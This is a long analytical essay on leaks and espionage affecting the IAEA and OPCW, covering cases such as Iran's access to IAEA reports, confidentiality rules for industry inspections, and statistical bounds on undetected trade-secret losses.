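The most damaging of the five cases began more than a decade earlier but only came to light in May 2022. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials annotated them and discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations. They considered falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. According to the article, they aimed to conceal suspected past work on nuclear weapons, and top officials prepared cover stories and falsified a record.

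The newspaper reviewed the documents itself, but they had come through Israeli intelligence. They were among the more than 100,000 documents and files that Israel took in its 2018 raid on Iran's nuclear archive, according to Daily Alert (2022). Israel has an interest in portraying Iran as deceiving inspectors, so its account alone would not be sufficient evidence.

The wider story has some support from elsewhere. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Gchine Coverup Part 3* discusses archive documents that the Journal obtained about Gchine, a uranium mining site for which Iran devised a cover story. The institute had earlier checked documents on the same case against official Iranian websites and IAEA reports from the period. This is better evidence that Iran devised a cover story than that it acquired the agency's records. Still, the account is probably true. Some retellings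 go further than the evidence. Israel Hayom's *Iran used confidential IAEA documents to mislead agency* (2022) opens by saying that Iran used the reports for two decades, whereas the Journal wrote that Iran had gained access to them almost two decades earlier.

The Iranian officials said the reports came from "intelligence methods", which could mean a hacker, a bribed employee or a helpful diplomat from another country. The case may therefore have been a theft or a leak, and the IAEA would need different remedies for each.

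Either way, the inspected party learned what the inspectors knew. According to the Journal's article, as quoted by Daily Alert, Iran could use this knowledge to admit to what the agency already knew, reveal what inspectors would probably discover anyway, and "better hide what the IAEA does not yet know".

Suppose inspectors have a foreign supplier's record of selling vacuum pumps to a university, and they ask the university what equipment it has bought. Officials who have not seen the inspectors' file must guess how much to admit, and if they deny the purchase, the inspectors will know they are lying. Officials who have seen the file can admit to buying the pumps, produce paperwork for a civilian project, and leave out a second purchase that the file does not mention. The inspectors may then find the university more credible than before, because its answer matches their evidence.

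Confidential reports can also contain clues to the agency's sources. A state that reads them might work out which supplier or foreign government provided a particular fact and cut off that source. The published summaries of the Journal's article do not report that Iran did this, but other governments would have reason to fear it when deciding what to share with the IAEA.

### ElBaradei's telephone calls

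The United States was intercepting the agency's conversations with Iran around the time Iran was obtaining the agency's reports. In *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*, published in the *Washington Post*, Linzer (2004) reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, and Iranian diplomats. Three US government officials told her that the administration was searching the calls for material it could use to remove him from office.

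The United States said it objected to ElBaradei because heads of UN bodies should serve no more than two terms, a non-binding recommendation that some UN members had adopted. The Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reports that some Western officials were also dissatisfied that he had not called for a formal finding of non-compliance against Iran. The US administration could not find a candidate willing to oppose him, and he ran unopposed for a third term.

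The story relies on unnamed officials, but the agency hardly disputed it. The Week's *U.S. spied on IAEA* quotes its spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, as saying, "We've always assumed that this kind of thing goes on." The officials' account does not establish which end of the line the Americans tapped. If they tapped the Iranian diplomats' telephones, no security measure at the IAEA could have kept the calls private.

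The result for Iran was the same, since whatever its diplomats told ElBaradei in those calls also reached Washington. Iran has long accused inspectors of passing its secrets to its enemies, but in this case the United States could listen to the calls directly. Washington might also have learned something about the agency's plans, depending on how freely ElBaradei spoke.

### The old IAEA server

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo, a Persian word for the swallow, posted data from an IAEA server online. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reported that the data included contact details for more than 100 scientists associated with the agency. The hackers urged the scientists to sign a petition for an open investigation of Israel's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). The group's Iranian name and its complaint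 about Israel are not enough to show that the Iranian government was involved.

The IAEA confirmed the theft and said the data came from an old server it had shut down some time before. Its experts had been working to remove any vulnerability in the server before the attack. Amano, by then Director General, said the hacking had happened several months earlier. "We don't know everything," he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*, but he was confident that nobody had stolen safeguards information.

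The day after Amano spoke, the agency declined to comment on a second posting by the hackers. According to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information*, the group said it was publishing more data to prove that it could reach "highly sensitive information". Hackers have reason to exaggerate, and the press accounts identify no stolen inspection file. Amano's confidence may well have been justified, but he expressed it before the second posting appeared and while the agency was still investigating.

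The known harm was to the scientists. Several Iranian nuclear scientists had died in attacks over the previous three years, so a list of people who worked with the IAEA could look like a list of targets. Nobody has reported that anyone used it that way.

### How the five cases compare

| Case | Attacker | Target | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElBaradei's calls, reported in 2004 | United States, according to three of its officials | Talks between the Director General and Iranian diplomats | Washington heard private diplomacy; the effort to replace ElBaradei failed |
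| IAEA reports, 2004–2006 | Iran, by unknown means | The agency's confidential reports | Iran could fit its answers to what inspectors knew |
| IAEA server, 2012 | Hackers calling themselves Parastoo | Data on an old server | Publication of scientists' contact details |
| Car park in The Hague, April 2018 | Russia's GRU, according to the Dutch, British and American governments | The OPCW's network | None known |
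| Skripal laboratory finding, April 2018 | Unknown; Russia used the information | Results from the Spiez laboratory | A misleading public claim, which the OPCW answered within days |

Publicity is a poor guide to damage. Ministers held press conferences about the car park operation, in which the OPCW apparently lost nothing, while Iran's possession of IAEA reports stayed out of the newspapers for some sixteen years. Parastoo and Lavrov both revealed the loss of information by publishing it, but a government that wants to outwit inspectors does better to keep quiet. Iran's possession of the reports became known because Israel raided an archive, and similar thefts could easily remain unknown.

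In all five cases, hackers, journalists or governments broke the news before the agency concerned announced anything, each for their own reasons. The Dutch ministry said that it rarely publicises intelligence findings, and did so this time to make it harder for the four officers to work abroad again. If it had chosen to keep watching them instead, the public might not know what happened in the car park.

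The OPCW also benefited from a capable host government that had strong reasons to stop a Russian operation. A host might be less eager to expose eavesdropping by a close ally. Each agency's member states take different sides in its disputes, so neither agency can safely rely on a single member for all its counter-espionage.

Even if an inspector follows every rule at the plant and tells no one about the work, the report can still be stolen from headquarters. After the inspector submits it, its safety depends on the agency's network and outside laboratories, and on everyone else with access. The inspector's secrecy agreement does not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the file. Keeping photographs and plans locked up at the plant, as the OPCW's rules sometimes allow, gives better protection against such theft.

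Arias told the Council in October 2018 that the revised budget for 2019 included a proposal for a special fund to buy more security tools and services for headquarters. The agency also began preparing its report on the malicious software for member states, which may have known more about the intrusions than the public did.

### The OPCW's count of breaches

The famous cases seem to be a small part of the record, judging by a measure the OPCW now publishes of its own performance. The OPCW (2025) counted the "confidentiality-related incidents" that developed into breaches in each of three years.

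| Year | Target | Breaches | Share in the highest-impact category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 or fewer | 14 | 0% |
| 2023 | 15 or fewer | 26 | 4% |
| 2024 | 14 or fewer | 23 | 4% |

The OPCW's figures add up to 63 breaches in three years. The percentages work out to about one serious breach in 2023 and another in 2024, against a target of none. The OPCW does not describe either case or say how many of the 63 breaches were mistakes by its staff, mistakes by member states, or the work of outsiders, so the figures do not show that anything was stolen.

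In some of the incidents, member states evidently sent confidential information to the Secretariat insecurely. The OPCW credits training for national authorities in 2024 with reducing such incidents. It defines a breach broadly, so many of the others may have been small handling errors that exposed nothing to an outsider. The rise after 2022 may partly reflect better reporting, since an organisation that looks harder for errors will find more of them.

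The OPCW missed its target in both 2023 and 2024, although its Office of Confidentiality and Security had 44 posts. Breaches of some kind occurred about twice a month in those years.

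## Commercial secrets in industry inspections

By the end of 2024, OPCW inspectors had carried out nearly 4,800 inspections at chemical plants and related facilities. No trade-secret case appears in the organisation's report for 2024 or in its statements about the Confidentiality Commission, though these documents describe intruders in the headquarters and repeated mistakes with confidential papers. The IAEA has inspected private plants for longer but publishes less about its lapses.

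### What companies feared

In 1993, four years before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, studied how the treaty would affect the American chemical industry. It considered the risk that a foreign government might use inspections as cover for industrial espionage. Inspectors come from many countries, including some whose chemical firms compete with the plant under inspection, and they take their knowledge home when they leave the OPCW.

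A patent discloses how to make a product, but firms often keep secret the details that make production cheap, such as the catalyst, the temperature or the order of the steps. An experienced chemical engineer could guess some of these from the size of a reactor and the pipes that run to it. The OPCW's confidentiality policy warns that inspectors can acquire information through any "human sense" and merely by being on the site, and that even their clothes could become a source.

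Samples were a particular worry. Inspectors take them to look for chemicals that the Convention controls, but samples also contain traces of other substances from the process, including by-products that might point to a secret catalyst. The policy acknowledges the concern that a laboratory checking for compliance might uncover unrelated confidential information.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main American trade body, nevertheless supported the treaty. Its endorsement carried some weight because chemical companies had hosted trial inspections and advised the negotiators. The association also had a commercial interest in ratification. The Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so American exporters stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out.

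Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who had also run a pharmaceutical company, opposed ratification before the Senate in 1997. He argued that large companies could cope with the new rules more easily than small and medium-sized ones. This was a fair point about whom the association represented, since a small firm may depend on a single secret process and lack the lawyers and security staff that a large firm has to prepare for a visit.

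### What happens during a visit

The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and close precursors with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Inspectors also visit "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not on any schedule.

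Suppose a company uses a secret catalyst to make a flame retardant that is on Schedule 2. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, the company's government gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection. The company can use the time to put away papers that have nothing to do with the declared chemical. When the team arrives, plant staff brief it for up to three hours on the site, the safety rules and the areas they consider sensitive. Government officials then escort the inspectors around the plant.

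A plant that receives repeated visits usually has a facility agreement, which settles many disputes in advance. According to the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the agreement should specify which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they may take samples, and where on the site confidential papers will stay. Under the policy, the team, the government and the plant should also agree on how much access each inspector gets. For example, a chemist who needs to see the reactor may not need to see the sales ledger.

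Challenge inspections, which one member state can demand at short notice if it suspects another of cheating, have the most detailed rules on managed access. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. A representative of the accusing state may observe if the host agrees. Challenge inspections are potentially the riskiest visits for a company, but no state requested one in 2023 or 2024. During routine visits, the host may also take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidential information, as long as it still demonstrates compliance.

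At a flame retardant plant, for example, the company could hide the label on a catalyst drum and let inspectors check that the equipment and production records match its declaration. If the inspectors had a good reason to examine the drum, the company would have to offer some other way to satisfy them. It could not cite trade secrets to avoid explaining a suspicious reactor.

Inspectors normally ask the host to take photographs, so the company knows what each picture shows. Plant staff usually draw the samples while inspectors watch, and the host may keep a duplicate. Where possible, the team analyses samples on site. The software for its instruments can compare the results with a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention and hide everything else, which greatly reduces what an inspector could learn about the plant's catalyst.

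Samples that leave the site are harder to control. The OPCW can send them to designated laboratories, which must sign secrecy agreements and destroy or return the samples when they finish. At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 countries were designated for environmental samples. In 2018 Russia's foreign minister made public the Spiez laboratory's results, which shows that findings from this network can become public. American law avoids part of the problem by forbidding the transfer of samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad.

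The policy also covers anything inspectors might accidentally take out of the plant. They may have to change their clothes, leave personal items outside an area or clean their equipment again before they leave. If cleaning is not enough, the team can send an instrument to the Secretariat under joint seal for decontamination, leave a detachable part behind or, as a last resort, leave the whole instrument at the plant.

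Before the team goes home, it gives the host its preliminary findings, with a list of samples and copies of the documents and data it wants to take away. The host can check these for secrets. Under the policy, information that the state regards as confidential may leave the site only if the state consents or has received a copy. If the team still considers information relevant to compliance after full consultation, it may keep it in the findings even if the host objects.

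This review is probably a company's most useful protection, because the company can object before the papers leave the building. It does little to protect what an inspector remembers. An inspector who recognised the catalyst could write nothing down, sign the agreed findings and tell a competitor a year later.

At headquarters, staff store information about plants under codes, so a stray page should not reveal which plant it describes. The system must record who has opened each confidential item and when. An employee normally needs an authorised senior colleague's consent to copy anything classified as Highly Protected, and each copy gets a number. These rules would make a leaked document easier to trace than a leaked conversation.

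### Five years, or for life?

American companies may think inspectors are free to talk after five years. *Disclosure of confidential business information*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, states that inspectors' contracts and the Confidentiality Annex forbid them to disclose confidential information during their employment and for five years afterwards.

The American regulation conflates two provisions of the annex. In the copy of the annex with numbered paragraphs on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, the five-year limit applies only to the secrecy agreement required by paragraph 9, while the ban on disclosure in paragraph 7 never expires. The standard agreement, which OPCW (2015) reproduces, cites paragraph 9 as its basis.

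A breach becomes harder to act on in the sixth year. Under the policy, the Director-General must consider using the secrecy agreement in any legal action, but by then the agreement has lapsed. The OPCW can still impose its own sanctions, but these have little effect on former employees who have already collected their money and don't want to return. A company with a process that will stay valuable for twenty years should assume that the duty is permanent but enforcement is weak.

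Under the OPCW's policy, information supplied by a state stays classified indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit, and nobody may declassify it without the state's written consent. The OPCW's annual reports still refer to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that country wants its name treated as Highly Protected. Outside writers have long identified it as South Korea.

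The American government marks all plant information in its declarations as Protected. It marks business secrets that inspectors see on a visit as Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how sensitive they are. Advance notices of trade in Schedule 1 chemicals fall outside the special rules for business information, although other laws restrict their release.

Even if the OPCW followed every rule, an American company's secrets could still get out through its own government. The U.S. government must give confidential business information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if its chairman or senior minority member asks in writing, and must share it with other federal agencies that need it to enforce the law. It can also release the information to the public if it decides that this is in the national interest. It would normally warn the company first, unless a warning would harm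 national security or law enforcement.

### How many inspections there have been

OPCW inspectors had completed their 3,000th industry inspection by August 2015. OPCW (2025) gives the number of inspections for each year since, and how many of them involved sampling.

| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with sampling and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
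| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |

There were 1,682 inspections from 2016 to 2024. With the first 3,000 and probably about 90 more in the last months of 2015, the total was about 4,770 by the end of 2024. If inspectors have kept up the pace of 200 a year, it passed 5,000 during 2026.

Sampling is one of the industry's main fears because samples could reveal more about a process than other evidence. Over the ten years, however, inspectors took samples at only 55 of 1,923 inspections, or just under 3%, and most companies have never had to provide them. The protections for samples have therefore had far less testing than the total number of inspections suggests.

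At the end of 2024, 5,072 facilities in 80 countries were subject to inspection under the Convention. Inspectors visited 18% of the Schedule 2 sites that year but only 3% of the "other" chemical plants, which make up most of the total. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average "other" plant about once every 32 years.

The visits are also short. Inspections of Schedule 2 sites averaged 18 inspector days in 2024, which could mean six people for three days, and inspections of the other plants averaged about eight. OPCW (2024) gives similar figures for the previous year. Inspectors have enough time to learn something valuable, but a company's own engineers and contractors spend years with the same equipment.

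Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, although 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 cases they recommended adding information to a declaration. Errors in declarations led to three inspections at plants that should not have been on the list. More careful paperwork would have prevented those three companies from taking the risk of letting a foreign team onto their sites for no benefit to the Convention.

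To save money, the OPCW often sends a team directly from one plant to the next. It made 54 such trips in 2024, 12 of them across a border. The team may arrive at the second plant carrying confidential papers from the first, which may be a competitor. The policy requires special procedures for carrying information between sites.

Declarations expose many more companies than inspections do. Member states had 5,502 declarable facilities at the end of 2024, and they report on these to the OPCW every year. The OPCW runs a secure electronic system for sending the data, and 66 countries had registered users. At least 14 of the 80 countries with plants subject to inspection must therefore have sent theirs another way, such as by hand.

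### What has gone wrong

The Director-General must submit a separate report on confidentiality each year. OPCW (2022) lists the report for 2021 among the Executive Council's business. Under the policy, these reports should state how many confidential items the Secretariat handled and how many people it cleared to see them, along with any losses and any investigations of staff. The Secretariat must treat even a suspected loss as a possible breach, so a report should mention, for example, a laptop that an inspector left on a train.

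The confidentiality section of the OPCW's general report for 2024 mentions no lost equipment, missing samples or company complaints about trade secrets. The section is shorter and less detailed than the confidentiality reports, so it could omit a small incident that one of them includes.

The OPCW reports that member states made 10 errors in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before. It counted 26 breaches in 2023 and 23 in 2024. The states' errors could account for nearly all the breaches in 2023 but at most 10 in 2024, so at least 13 that year had some other cause. Either the two counts have little overlap, or breaches by people outside the member governments rose sharply while the governments made fewer errors. The OPCW does not explain which, or how many of the breaches involved a company's data.

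In the most alarming physical incident, on 3 December 2021, intruders forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters and reached the secure area, damaging the premises and slightly injuring a guard. The OPCW said that confidential information from member states "remained protected". This is plausible, since the policy also requires locked storage inside the building, but the OPCW was reporting on its own security failure.

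Companies that send secrets to the OPCW in The Hague have an interest in its physical security. The OPCW set aside €810,000 to begin strengthening the weakest points. Three years later it had rebuilt the entrance lobby with new turnstiles and floor-to-ceiling glass, but it needed another €6 million to fully meet the United Nations' minimum security standards. Half of that was for a new perimeter fence and intrusion detection, and the Netherlands had agreed to contribute €1 million towards these.

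Hacking attempts have also continued. In 2024 the OPCW recorded a high volume of malicious software and deceptive emails, some of it sophisticated and aimed at particular employees. That year it introduced a tool to control accounts with special access to its systems. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, also announced a new label, "OPCW OFFICIAL", for all unclassified material. According to the general report, the label is mainly meant to protect routine information below the three confidential grades.

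In its first 19 years, the Confidentiality Commission was never asked to resolve a dispute (OPCW, 2016). Its members spent their eighteenth meeting practising how they would handle one.

The Commission's members were still practising on mock cases eight years later. Odette Melono, the Deputy Director-General, told their 2024 meeting that that year's case would cover conciliation and arbitration. Staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that acts as the Commission's registry, would help with the exercise for the first time. Melono described the members as ready to act "if called upon" and mentioned no real case. The general report for that year adds only that the members discussed how to keep working in extraordinary circumstances.

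There have been no cases, partly because the rules do not let companies bring one themselves. Some governments may have settled complaints privately before they reached the Commission.

The OPCW also meets regularly with two trade bodies, the International Council of Chemical Associations and the International Chemical Trade Association. According to the OPCW's report for 2024, participants in that year's coordination meeting with industry discussed cybersecurity, chemical safety and industry trends. The report mentions no complaint about inspectors. The associations would probably have raised a serious theft of secrets somewhere, but they value good relations with the OPCW, and the OPCW wrote this summary.

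### Who would pay for a lost secret

The annex frees the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, but some lawyers have questioned how far that protection reaches. *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff*, an academic article, examines whether the Convention's liability rules differ from general international law and whether they can excuse the staff involved.

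US companies can also sue the federal government under the 1998 law implementing the Convention if an inspector's actions amount to taking their property without compensation. A company must first present enough evidence to suggest that someone from the OPCW disclosed or took its proprietary information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim. This helps the company, which might be able to show that a competitor suddenly has its process, but not exactly how the competitor got it.

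The OPCW's report for 2024 does not mention a compensation claim by any company. According to the report, OPCW lawyers appeared before courts and tribunals, but the only one named hears employment cases. A suit under the American law might not appear in the report, since the defendant would be the United States.

### Enrichment plants

The IAEA faced the same problem earlier and more acutely. A centrifuge enrichment plant separates uranium isotopes in cascades of fast-spinning cylinders. The design of these machines is very valuable to a competitor and even more valuable to a government that wants a bomb. If an inspector leaked it, the inspection system could spread the technology whose misuse it exists to detect.

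To protect owners' secrets, the model safeguards agreement lets a state ask inspectors to study particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises, so that it doesn't have to be sent to Vienna. The state can also ask the agency to draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive process step. Inspectors can then measure the nuclear material going in and out without learning everything that happens in between.

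Keeping inspectors outside a boundary is less satisfactory for an enrichment cascade. If they never enter the cascade hall, the operator might rearrange the pipes to make highly enriched uranium from undeclared material. But if they can move freely inside, they will see the technology the owner most wants to hide.

Six countries with an interest in centrifuges negotiated a compromise between 1980 and 1983, together with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The countries were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, and the talks became known as the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Under the compromise, inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls. They would also make a limited number of unannounced visits inside, following agreed routes and looking for changes in the equipment.

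The operator would have to let inspectors into the enrichment hall within about two hours of a request. That was long enough to cover a sensitive component but too short to dismantle pipework set up to produce weapons-grade uranium and hide the evidence. The arrangement let the owners keep much of their design secret while giving inspectors a reasonable chance of catching the most serious cheating.

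Since the 1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton swabs to collect tiny particles of uranium. The particles can show how highly a plant has enriched uranium, even if inspectors have not examined the centrifuges closely. As with chemical samples, the owner has to trust the laboratory to look only for what the agency needs to know.

The concern persisted after these arrangements came into use. Germany and Japan, which both had commercial centrifuge plants by the mid-1990s, were among the countries that asked for stronger secrecy rules in the Additional Protocol. Companies that own such plants have reasons to keep any complaints private. They sell fuel services to foreign customers who expect international safeguards, and a public quarrel about leaked designs would alarm their own governments.

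The IAEA does not appear to publish a yearly count of breaches, as the OPCW does. The best outside statement about the IAEA's record with commercial secrets is still from Rosenthal and colleagues, who said in 2010 that they knew of no violation. They were well placed to hear of a serious case, although a company and its government could have kept one secret.

The closest thing to a counterexample at an enrichment plant is the removal of the pages from Fordow in May 2025, the kind of accident that on-site storage should prevent. But Fordow belongs to the Iranian state, and nobody has shown that the pages reached a competitor.

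The best-known theft of centrifuge technology was by an industry employee, not an inspector. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm, a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. His job gave him access to centrifuge designs, and he used what he took to help build Pakistan's enrichment programme. The arrangements for inspectors were meant to deny them the time he had with the drawings and the contacts he had with suppliers.

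## How much the lack of reported breaches proves

No public record identifies a company whose trade secrets leaked through an OPCW inspection. This may be because no secrets have leaked, or because such leaks rarely become public.

### From a lost secret to a public report

The public normally learns of a loss of confidential information only after five steps, and at each step someone has a reason to keep quiet.

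1. The owner notices. Nothing goes missing when someone copies a recipe. The first sign may be a rival that suddenly makes the same product more cheaply, and the rival will say that its own chemists worked out the process.

2. The owner traces the loss to the inspection. Employees, contractors and suppliers also know parts of the process, and hackers may have been in the company's network. The managers who prepared the plant for the visit may not be keen to discover that they left something on show.

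3. The owner complains. This means explaining the secret to more people, and it may alarm customers and investors. The company's government may also want to avoid a quarrel with the OPCW, particularly if its own escorts were in the room.

4. The agency investigates. A finding against an inspector would make other plants more wary of admitting his colleagues, and by then he may have left the OPCW and gone home.

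5. Someone publishes the result. The company and the agency may both prefer a quiet settlement, and a journalist who hears a rumour about a catalyst will struggle to confirm it.

A company can skip the later steps by suing or going to the press, but not the first two.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that every inspection carries the same small chance p of a loss, and that every loss becomes public. The chance of n inspections without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n inspections pass without a loss, p is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that the OPCW had carried out 3,000 industry inspections, which gives an upper bound of 0.1%, or one loss per thousand inspections. The roughly 4,770 industry inspections up to the end of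 2024 lower the bound to 0.063%.

If only a fraction d of losses ever becomes public, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of public losses, p × d, so the upper bound on p is 3/(nd).

| Share of losses that become public (d) | No known loss in 3,000 inspections | No known loss in 4,770 | One known loss in 4,770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.063% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.63% | 1% |
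| 1% | 10% | 6.3% | 9.9% |

The last column uses 4.7/n instead of 3/n. If the expected number of known losses is λ, the chance of seeing one or none is e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which equals 5% when λ is about 4.7. A single confirmed case would therefore raise the bound by a little more than half. Lowering d from 10% to 1% would raise it tenfold, so good evidence about d would change the estimate much more than a first confirmed case.

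All these figures are ceilings. At d = 1% the record cannot rule out about 300 losses, but it is also consistent with none.

Medical researchers commonly use the rule of three when a trial finds no cases of some side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. In a good trial someone checks every patient, but nobody goes back to each chemical plant to check for lost secrets. The OPCW's record is therefore more like the reports of side effects that come in after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

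The calculation also wrongly assumes that inspections are independent and alike. The same inspectors visit many plants. If, for illustration, 300 people have served on the teams and leaks depend on which inspectors are dishonest, the sample is only those 300 people. Even with perfect detection, up to 1% of inspectors could be passing on secrets, each from dozens of plants.

Many plants probably have nothing worth stealing. If only one in five has something worth stealing, the useful sample shrinks to about 950 inspections and the basic bound rises to 0.3%. For the 55 visits with sampling in the ten years to 2024, the bound is about 5% even if every loss becomes public. Recent inspections are also weaker evidence than old ones, because a secret lost last year may not have turned up in a rival's product yet.

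It isn't even certain that no breach has involved a company's process, since one of the 63 breaches that the OPCW counted from 2022 to 2024 could have.

### How often companies detect and report theft

Surveys are more informative about the later steps than about the first, since a company cannot tell an interviewer about a theft it never noticed. In *Spione in der Produktion*, a study of German manufacturers, Bollhöfer and Jäger (2018) call such cases the "double dark field", to distinguish them from incidents that companies know about but keep to themselves. In their survey, 11% of manufacturers knew of or suspected spying in the previous five years. The share was 16% in chemicals and pharmaceuticals and 18% among companies with at least 250 employees. Bollhöfer and Jäger attribute the higher share among large firms partly to their early-warning systems, and they suspect that small firms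 miss more attacks. A small firm that depends on one secret process may therefore be the least likely to find out that the process has been stolen.

Companies are often unsure even about recent incidents. *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, surveyed 1,003 companies about theft, industrial espionage and sabotage in the past year. It found that 67% were certain they had been victims and another 29% only suspected it, up from 10% a year earlier. Of those damaged by cyberattacks, 59% blamed poor detection. Half of the companies that knew something about the attackers had learned it from the authorities. The authorities would find it harder to help if an inspector talked to a competitor after returning to his own country.

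Other surveys give very different totals. *Nine percent of businesses fall victim to espionage* (Glitz, Kohaut and Möller, 2025) found, from a representative sample, that 8.9% of German businesses had a confirmed attack in five years. Bitkom's figure is higher partly because it includes sabotage and stolen laptops and leaves out the smallest firms. *Wirtschaftsspionage in der Schweiz* (Zwahlen, Marti and colleagues, 2020) found that 15% of companies in Switzerland that answered a questionnaire reported economic espionage, compared with a third of those interviewed in person. The two groups were chosen differently, so greater candour in interviews may not explain the gap. None of these surveys can measure the share of thefts that goes unnoticed.

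There is better evidence on what companies do once they know of a breach. The European Commission's *Study on Trade Secrets and Confidential Business Information in the Internal Market* (2013) covered 537 companies, of which 140 reported thefts or attempted thefts of secrets over ten years. Of those 140, 57 (41%) went to court in the EU. Among those that did not, 43% cited the difficulty of collecting evidence, 30% cited the publicity, and 14% cited fear of losing the secret in the proceedings. In an older survey described in eWeek's *Corporate Espionage Easier and Lucrative as Companies Under-Report Breaches*, only 30% of organisations said they reported every loss of intellectual property, and about 60% said they would "pick and choose" which to report.

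Delay also makes breaches harder to investigate. A representative of Germany's federal police said in DW's *German firms warned about industrial espionage* that the authorities can succeed only if companies notify them of breaches immediately. A company that links a rival's new product to an inspection four years earlier is too late to report the suspected breach promptly.

Suppose owners notice 40% of losses and trace a quarter of those to the inspection. Half of these owners complain, investigators confirm 60% of the complaints, and half of the confirmed cases become public. Multiplying the five figures gives a d of 1.5%, and with 4,770 inspections the bound is about 4%. Only the share who complain has much support in the surveys, and the other four figures are guesses. But for secrets an inspector carries away in his head, a d between 1% and 10% seems reasonable, and the true value could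 be lower. Document thefts are easier to trace and would probably become public more often.

Even the pessimistic bound, a 6.3% chance of loss per inspection, looks less alarming as a yearly risk. An "other" chemical plant can expect an inspection about once in 32 years, so the bound comes to 0.2% a year. By comparison, 1.9% of the businesses in the survey by Glitz and colleagues had a confirmed digital theft of data in five years, or about 0.4% a year, counting only the thefts they noticed. The bound is higher for Schedule 2 sites, at about 1.1% a year, because 18% of them are inspected each year.

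### Four explanations for the silence

Good security alone cannot explain the lack of reported breaches at the OPCW. If the agency's protections worked, breaches of any kind would be rare, and staff would catch them early. The OPCW's yearly breach counts and its late discovery of Ian Henderson's USB drive fit this poorly. This is only mild evidence against good protection, because most of the counted breaches may have been trivial.

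Inspectors may also see little worth stealing. This would fit with the short visits, the rarity of sampling and the plant's right to cover sensitive equipment. In that case, companies would worry little even about careless handling of their files, and any losses would occur mostly where inspectors see the most, at Schedule 2 sites and on visits with sampling.

Spies may have easier ways to get companies' secrets than through the OPCW or the IAEA. If so, the same kinds of companies should lose plenty of secrets in other ways, and they do. Glitz and colleagues found that 22% of German firms that do research had a confirmed attack in five years. Across all businesses with a confirmed attack, 62% had been hacked. Companies in the European Commission study mostly blamed competitors (53%) and former employees (45%) for thefts and attempts. When asked about future risks, 25% rated former employees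 as a high risk, compared with 11% for regulatory agencies.

Physical access is still useful to spies. When Bollhöfer and Jäger asked 86 small and medium-sized manufacturers what their incidents were connected with, 20% mentioned visitors to the company and 67% mentioned opening malicious emails. Visitors include salespeople and customers, who come far more often than OPCW inspectors do. But if companies get much better at stopping hackers, spies might find inspections more attractive than they do now.

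The last possibility is that secrets have been leaking and nobody has noticed. If so, some cases should surface late and by accident, through a defector, a lawsuit or a stolen archive, as Iran's copies of IAEA reports did after some sixteen years. A leak from the earliest OPCW inspections would have had almost three decades to surface this way. If there had been 1,000 losses and 1% came to light, one would expect ten known cases, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. If only 0.1% came to light, one would expect a single known case, and seeing none would be unremarkable.

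Large-scale theft therefore looks unlikely unless it is almost perfectly hidden, but scattered losses are quite possible. The limited value of what inspectors see and the existence of easier ways to get the information probably explain most of the lack of reported breaches, because there is direct evidence for both. Protective measures also contribute, since covering equipment is one reason inspectors see so little.

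### Why political leaks are easier to count

Someone who leaks an IAEA report on Iran wants people to read it, and publication reveals the leak, so nearly all such leaks come to light. A competitor who buys a process secret gains only while the owner is unaware, because the owner could otherwise sue or change the process. Both buyer and seller will therefore try to keep the sale quiet for as long as the secret is valuable.

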